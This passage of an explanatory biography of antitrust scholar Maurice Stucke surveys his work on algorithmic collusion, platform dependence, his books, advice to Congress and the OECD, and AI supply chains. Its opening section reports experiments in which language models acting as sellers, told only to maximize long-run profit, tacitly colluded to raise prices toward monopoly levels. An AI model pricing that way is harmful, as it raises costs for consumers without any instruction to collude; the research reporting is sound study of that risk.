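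The pattern is hard to explain innocently, because a station with no competitors should also have gained if the software were just better at predicting demand. But the study cannot show which of the four scenarios applied, because vendors reveal little about their algorithms and two stations with the same vendor might be spokes of one hub.

The newest experiments use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. These models need no long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told two models acting as sellers, in ordinary language, to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the result held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. A prompt that repeated the emphasis on long-run profit produced profits close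 to a monopolist's, while one that mentioned selling more by charging less produced lower prices, though still above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted a worry about price wars into a model's written reasoning, the model charged more.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well collusion between AI sellers holds up when the sellers differ or their number grows. Two identical sellers using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one seller focused only on the short term and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. It was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

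That last figure is evidence against Ezrachi and Stucke's suggestion that algorithms could spread tacit collusion to markets with five or six large firms. Stucke later told the Senate that the number of firms might be eight.

For *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four AI sellers for 200 rounds, twenty times for each of eleven combinations of models. Lee scored profits from 0 for ordinary competition to 100 for a monopoly. When all four sellers used the same model, markets scored 79 with Anthropic's Claude, 72 with Google's Gemini and 24 with DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT set prices so far above the monopoly level that it gained nothing. These were each company's cheapest models. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although a market with one of each was significantly less collusive. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices up, while DeepSeek stayed slightly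 cheaper and made the most profit, which could make it hard for a court to decide which seller was responsible.

Laboratory experiments now routinely produce the Digital Eye, which was speculation in 2015. It is still unknown whether it happens in shops because, as Keppo and colleagues note, companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices. The experiments also leave out new competitors and large customers who bargain, both of which Ezrachi and Stucke expected to break up tacit collusion.

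### Personal prices and dependent businesses

One of the two other main concerns of *Virtual Competition* is "behavioral discrimination", Ezrachi and Stucke's term for tracking people to work out the most that each will pay. Their article gives the example of the insurer Allstate, whose algorithm estimated how likely customers were to shop around. Critics said that it produced prices from 90% below the standard rate to 800% above it, for reasons unrelated to risk. Some customers gain from such a system, so its overall effect is uncertain, but the losers are likely to be people who trust their insurer or have no time to compare. Personal prices also make tacit collusion harder, because sellers cannot see each other's prices to match them. Collusion and behavioral discrimination are therefore unlikely to be at their worst in the same market.

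The other concern is dependence on large platforms. App developers need Apple's or Google's store to reach customers, but may also compete with the store's owner. "Frenemy" is the term used for this relationship in the book's description on AbeBooks, a bookselling site. In 2014, for example, Google removed Disconnect, an app that blocked tracking, from its store. Google said the app interfered with other apps, while Disconnect said the app threatened Google's advertising income. Both could be true, so these disputes are hard to judge from outside.

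### Three later books

In *Competition Overdose* (2020), Ezrachi and Stucke argue that competition itself does harm when companies can win by exploiting customers or lowering standards. Hotel "resort fees" are an example. Suppose two hotels charge $200, and one starts to advertise $170 and add a $40 fee at the end. Its rooms look cheaper even though they now cost $210. The other hotel must do the same or lose bookings, and having more hotels in the market would increase that pressure.

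An economist might object that the problem here is hidden information, and that competition works once everyone has to show the full price. The FTC has required hotels to do this since May 2025. Ezrachi and Stucke can accept that remedy, since they want to improve the rules of competition, not abolish it. Their argument is more useful against the belief that adding competitors is enough to fix a market than against competition itself.

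Stucke wrote *Breaking Away* (2022) alone. It is about "data-opolies", Stucke's word for firms whose market power rests on their control of personal data. Many reformers want to make these firms share data so that others can compete, and Stucke's work with Grunes on how data entrenches a firm seems to support this. But in *Breaking Away* Stucke warned that data sharing might not protect privacy. If the new competitors also make their money from advertising that depends on tracking, each has a reason to learn more about people than its rivals do. The 2025 order that Google share search data shows the difficulty. It may help competing search engines, but every company that receives the data could misuse it, so the judge required privacy safeguards.

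The obvious objection is Stucke and Grunes's own point about DuckDuckGo, that competition can give people a more private option. Stucke defended the argument in an April 2022 article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking and later added a reply to critics. The Institute's summary of the article makes the fairly modest claim that sharing data and encouraging competition "won't go far enough in protecting user privacy", which is compatible with competition helping somewhat. It remains in dispute whether enough people would choose a private service when one that tracks them can spend more on its free product. Stucke doubts they would, and wants legislators to restrict tracking for advertising first.

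In *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation* (2022), also written with Ezrachi, Stucke argues that the owners of large platforms discourage inventions that threaten their business and attract money and talent to those that serve it. The two call some of the results "toxic innovation", such as software that infers people's moods so that advertisers can reach them when they are vulnerable. Such software would count as progress if innovation were measured by patents or research spending.

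One difficulty is that nobody can observe the inventions that platforms prevented. Another is that somebody has to decide which of the inventions that do appear are toxic. The timing was also unlucky. A few months after the book came out, OpenAI, then a fairly small company, released ChatGPT and alarmed Google, whose researchers had invented much of the underlying technology. Ezrachi and Stucke could fairly answer that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's money and computers to build ChatGPT.

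## Advice to governments and recent work

Stucke's first known advisory role came soon after he left the Justice Department. As a senior fellow at the American Antitrust Institute, he led its media committee, which wrote a report to guide Barack Obama's new administration, according to Everand. He and Grunes had been writing about media mergers since 2001. He has also been one of the United States' non-governmental advisers to the International Competition Network, a forum where competition agencies from around the world compare methods. The network cannot give its members orders, but it publishes reports, and in 2020 Stucke cited one to Congress as evidence that there is no easy, uncontested way to measure harm to consumer welfare.

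That year he also joined the academic board of the Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against corporate concentration. Competition Policy International also lists him on the boards of the Academic Society for Competition Law and the Institute for Consumer Antitrust Studies. His biographers don't describe what he did on any of the three boards, so his written evidence to governments is a better record of his advice.

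### Advice on pricing software

In 2015 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, was investigating online platforms. In *Online Platforms and the EU Digital Single Market*, Stucke and Ezrachi (2015) told the committee how companies can use data and software to collude or to charge customers different prices. Ezrachi also appeared in person that October, according to the committee's transcript. In *Online Platforms and the Digital Single Market* (2016), the committee warned that new ways of collecting and analysing data could lead to new forms of collusion. It wanted to reform competition law and update existing rules without creating a broad new regime for platforms, according to the ScaleUp Institute. It also proposed a graded privacy label, which would help companies compete on privacy, as Stucke and Grunes wanted, but would not address software that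 keeps prices high.

Ezrachi and Stucke turned to that problem in *Algorithmic Collusion: Problems and Counter-Measures* (2017), a note for a session of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Since the law does not forbid tacit collusion, they looked for ways to make it break down. Their main proposal was a "collusion incubator". A competition agency would copy an industry's pricing programs, run them in a simulation until it behaved like the real market, and then change one condition at a time to see when prices fell. Ezrachi and Stucke admitted that the simulation would go out of date as the real programs learned. They had more serious doubts about auditing the programs, because a company can give a program a new goal after the audit, and a self-learning program changes by itself.

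One condition to test was how quickly sellers could match prices. Austria and Western Australia had already limited petrol stations to matching one another's prices once a day. The delay gives a station that cuts its price some time to win customers. A government could also allow immediate cuts and delay only increases, but Ezrachi and Stucke saw that this might help large chains punish the discounters it was meant to protect. Suppose a small station cuts its price from $2.00 to $1.90 and a large chain answers with $1.80. The small station cannot go straight back to $2.00, so it has to lose customers or cut again.

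They also wanted agencies that review mergers to consider how patient each company is. In the earlier illustration, a seller earned $500 a week at the high price, or $800 after a cut until its competitor responded and $400 from then on. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar of profit earned one response time from now. Keeping the price high is worth 500/(1 − *d*) and cutting it is worth 800 + 400*d*/(1 − *d*), so cutting is more profitable only if *d* is below 0.75. If the competitor takes four weeks to respond, a seller will cut its price if it values a dollar four weeks away at less than 75 cents. A company short of cash might value it that low, and if a more patient competitor buys the company, prices may rise for everybody. Ezrachi and Stucke suggested that an agency should consider whether such a company could borrow money instead of merging, since the debt payments would keep it in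 need of quick sales.

By the same arithmetic, if the competitor responds in a week, a price cut is profitable only if the seller values a dollar four weeks away at less than about 32 cents. If software responds in minutes, hardly any company is impatient enough to cut its price, so the proposed merger control would work least well in the markets that worried Ezrachi and Stucke most.

Wolters Kluwer reported that Ezrachi attended the session. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) includes several of the note's ideas, such as slower price changes, secret discounts, shopping software that works for consumers, and merger review in less concentrated markets, but not the incubator. The OECD's staff called some of these measures "less orthodox" and advised governments to move gradually, because nobody knew how large the problem was and many of the remedies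 could themselves harm competition.

### The House investigation

Stucke's advice to Congress was much broader. In 2019 a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee began investigating Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. He and Ezrachi gave the subcommittee a statement on data and privacy that October, and in March 2020 it invited him to propose reforms. In his *Invited Submission to the U.S. House Judiciary Subcommittee on Antitrust* (2020), Stucke blamed the courts for much of what he called America's "market power problem" and asked Congress to overrule them on several points.

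Stucke criticized a 2018 Supreme Court decision about American Express, which forbade shops to steer customers toward cheaper cards. The government had evidence that the rule had raised the fees shops paid, but the Court held that the government also had to define a relevant market. Stucke thought this was backwards, because courts define a market to estimate whether a company has the power to raise prices, and American Express had apparently already raised them. He also objected to a 2004 opinion in which the Court described monopoly pricing as an important part of the free-market system. He had found at least 38 later federal decisions that cited the remark.

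Stucke also criticized the Court's view that antitrust law mainly protects competition between brands. He suggested trying to bargain down the price of a BMW by quoting the price of an Audi, and then by quoting another BMW dealer. The second would probably work better, so he wanted a strong presumption against manufacturers' restrictions on their own dealers. The example is persuasive about haggling, but a manufacturer may restrict discounts so that dealers can afford test drives and good service, which may benefit customers who value them.

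Stucke wanted merger review to rely less on economic forecasts and more on presumptions. In 1963 the Supreme Court had presumed a bank merger unlawful because it would give one firm at least 30% of the market. He asked Congress to revive that approach and to presume against any acquisition by a dominant firm. He also supported a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would let people opt out of tracking. A company could still collect data it needed to run its service, but could not count targeted advertising as such a need.

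The subcommittee's Democratic staff published *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) that October, and the full committee adopted it the following April. The staff agreed with much of what Stucke had proposed, and recommended restating the goals of antitrust law to include workers, small businesses and democracy, overruling the American Express decision, and presuming that acquisitions by the dominant platforms are unlawful. Congress has not enacted any of these three changes. The overlap does not show that Stucke persuaded the staff, because several of these ideas were already common among reformers and the subcommittee had received 38 written submissions from 60 experts, according to Chilson in *Little Law And No New Regulator*.

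### The FTC and the New Brandeis school

Stucke was a senior policy adviser to the FTC in 2022-2023, according to ProMarket. Public biographies do not name his office or the subjects he handled, and he does not appear to have published an account of the job. In December 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department issued new Merger Guidelines with a presumption against mergers above a 30% market share. Stucke had asked for something very similar in 2020, but the resemblance is not evidence that he worked on the guidelines, because any antitrust lawyer would know the 1963 case on which the presumption is based.

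The FTC's chair at the time, Lina Khan, is probably the best-known member of the New Brandeis school. The school is named after Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who thought that concentrated business power endangered democracy as well as customers. In his submission, Stucke quoted Brandeis's view that people are not free "if dependent industrially on the arbitrary will of another". Members of the school generally prefer clear prohibitions to case-by-case economic analysis. They also want the law to protect workers, suppliers and small businesses, whether or not consumers pay more.

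Stucke and the economist Marshall Steinbaum proposed putting these aims into law as an "effective competition" standard. Courts would try to preserve market structures that protect everyone in a supply chain, keep opportunities open for competitors, promote people's autonomy and well-being, and disperse private power. These aims are close to the goal Stucke had proposed in his work on happiness, and they can also conflict. His presumptions partly solve this problem, because a judge deciding whether two breweries may merge can add up their market shares without comparing cheap beer with lost jobs. Congress would still have to make that comparison when setting the market-share limit.

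Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor and co-author of the leading treatise on American antitrust law, thinks this kind of policy would hurt the people it is supposed to help. In *Antitrust Populism*, Hovenkamp (2026) argues that large firms often have lower costs and charge less, so a policy against size can raise prices. Aircraft makers are bigger than French restaurants because building aircraft is cheaper on a large scale, and anticompetitive conduct isn't needed to explain the difference. In *Antitrust Policy After Trump*, Hovenkamp (2026) gives the example of a market with fifty small sellers that some people would call more competitive than a market with ten larger ones, even though its prices are higher. Higher prices also reduce sales and therefore jobs, which hurts workers. Hovenkamp adds that the movement has never explained how a court should measure "corporate power".

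Hovenkamp directs these criticisms at the movement, and the essays' examples come from other writers, such as Tim Wu. Stucke's submission addresses the same argument but predates Hovenkamp's criticisms by six years. He wrote that courts should leave alone monopolies that win through better products or internal growth. He argued that the existing policy had failed by its own standard and had "benefited neither consumers nor their welfare", because concentration and markups had risen during the forty years in which courts followed it. Economists disagree about the cause of those trends, which could be lax enforcement or technology that favours large, efficient firms. If the cause is technology, Hovenkamp's warning would apply.

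Stucke argued that a standard based on consumers is hard to apply when employers agree not to hire one another's staff, since the agreement lowers wages without necessarily raising prices. Hovenkamp counts workers among the people the present standard protects. A court could condemn the agreement under either position.

Stucke's proposal on predatory pricing is more vulnerable to Hovenkamp's criticism. A plaintiff must currently show that a monopolist's price is below cost and that the monopolist is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. Stucke would drop the second requirement. Suppose each item costs a monopolist $6 in materials and labour, or $8 with overheads. He would forbid any price below $6, and any price below $8 if there was evidence of anticompetitive intent. A monopolist charging $7 might then have to raise its price, even if it had no realistic chance of recovering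 the loss. Stucke proposed the change because predatory-pricing cases had almost disappeared. The Justice Department had brought its last one in 1999 and lost. The scarcity of cases shows that the test is hard to meet, but not how much real predation goes unpunished.

Stucke and Hovenkamp also disagree about history. Stucke traced the Court's "consumer welfare" language to a 1979 opinion that borrowed it from Robert Bork, a leading Chicago School lawyer. Hovenkamp replies that in 1911 the Court already named high prices, reduced output and poorer quality as the evils of monopoly, and that it has stated similar goals in every decade since. Both can be right, because the Court had these concerns before it adopted the phrase. Stucke himself quoted a 1958 opinion in which the Court wrote that competition brings the lowest prices and also helps to preserve democratic institutions. The justices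 evidently expected these effects to go together, so the passage gives little guidance for cases in which they conflict.

### Who will control AI?

In his writing on AI since leaving the FTC, Stucke has focused mainly on who controls the supplies needed to build it. His 2023 Senate testimony dealt with pricing software. His most important later work is an article with Ezrachi, *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (Stucke and Ezrachi, 2025), on whether AI will displace Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft or make them stronger. *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* accepted the article in April 2024, according to Oxford University's record, and the published version also covers events from later that year.

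Stucke and Ezrachi describe the AI industry as a chain. Chip makers, cloud companies and owners of data supply the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Other businesses then build apps on those models, often by sending users' requests to the developer's computers, which return answers. In a competitive market, they say, several companies would compete at every stage and none would operate at more than one. In 2024, however, Nvidia had about 80% of the market for the specialized chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67% of the market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021. A developer that could not get enough computing power might take an investment from one of these companies and spend the money on that company's servers. Microsoft had reportedly put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, and Amazon and Google had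 invested in Anthropic.

Stucke and Ezrachi worry most about businesses that build apps on other companies' AI models. Suppose a start-up builds a language-teaching app on a large company's model. Its users' requests provide data that can improve the model, which attracts more apps and makes it harder to launch a competing model. The model also adapts to the start-up's users, so switching to another model becomes harder. If the large company then releases its own language app, it can give the start-up a slower or older version of the model, remove the start-up's app from its store or cut off access altogether. The start-up would also struggle to build a replacement model, because the terms of OpenAI, Google and Meta all restricted the use of their services or outputs to develop other AI models.

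They compare the strategy to a Venus flytrap, which attracts insects with sweet sap before it closes. Their precedent is Android, which Google made open while it was attracting phone makers and app developers. Once about 75% of the world's mobile devices used Android, phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to feature its search engine and browser.

The article presents this as a risk. Stucke and Ezrachi accept that computing may become cheaper, that future models may need less data and that developers may find it easy to switch. They mention the French company Mistral, which said it had trained a model for about $22 million that performed similarly to models costing far more.

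Later events have only partly supported their argument. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the supply of its Claude models to Windsurf, a coding app, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. This closely matches what Stucke and Ezrachi had warned about, although Anthropic was not one of their five giants and Windsurf could still offer its users other companies' models. The data loop looks weaker than they suggested, because since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained its models on what businesses send through its programming interface unless they agree to it. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have also become a better alternative, and the best are now only some months behind the leading closed models.

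Barnett (2026) takes a more favourable view of the partnerships in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, arguing that they most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which large platforms supply money and computing power and smaller developers build the models. The same contract can fit both accounts, so whether the developer can later leave matters more. Stucke and Ezrachi thought Microsoft had the upper hand over OpenAI. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which supports Barnett's view, but OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

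Stucke and Ezrachi want courts to consider the power a company gains from owning several connected businesses, even when no single market is yet concentrated. They also want governments to consider structural separation, which would stop one company from operating at several stages of the chain. But they warn that AI companies are releasing models too quickly for fear of falling behind, a case of the harmful competition they described in *Competition Overdose*. More competitors could make this rush worse, so their proposals depend on safety rules that apply to every company.

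Stucke remains at the University of Tennessee, where he holds the Young professorship. He is also a research fellow at the university's Haslam College of Business and Baker School for Public Policy and Public Affairs, according to Columbia Business School. He advises governments, law firms, consumer groups and multinational companies on competition and privacy.
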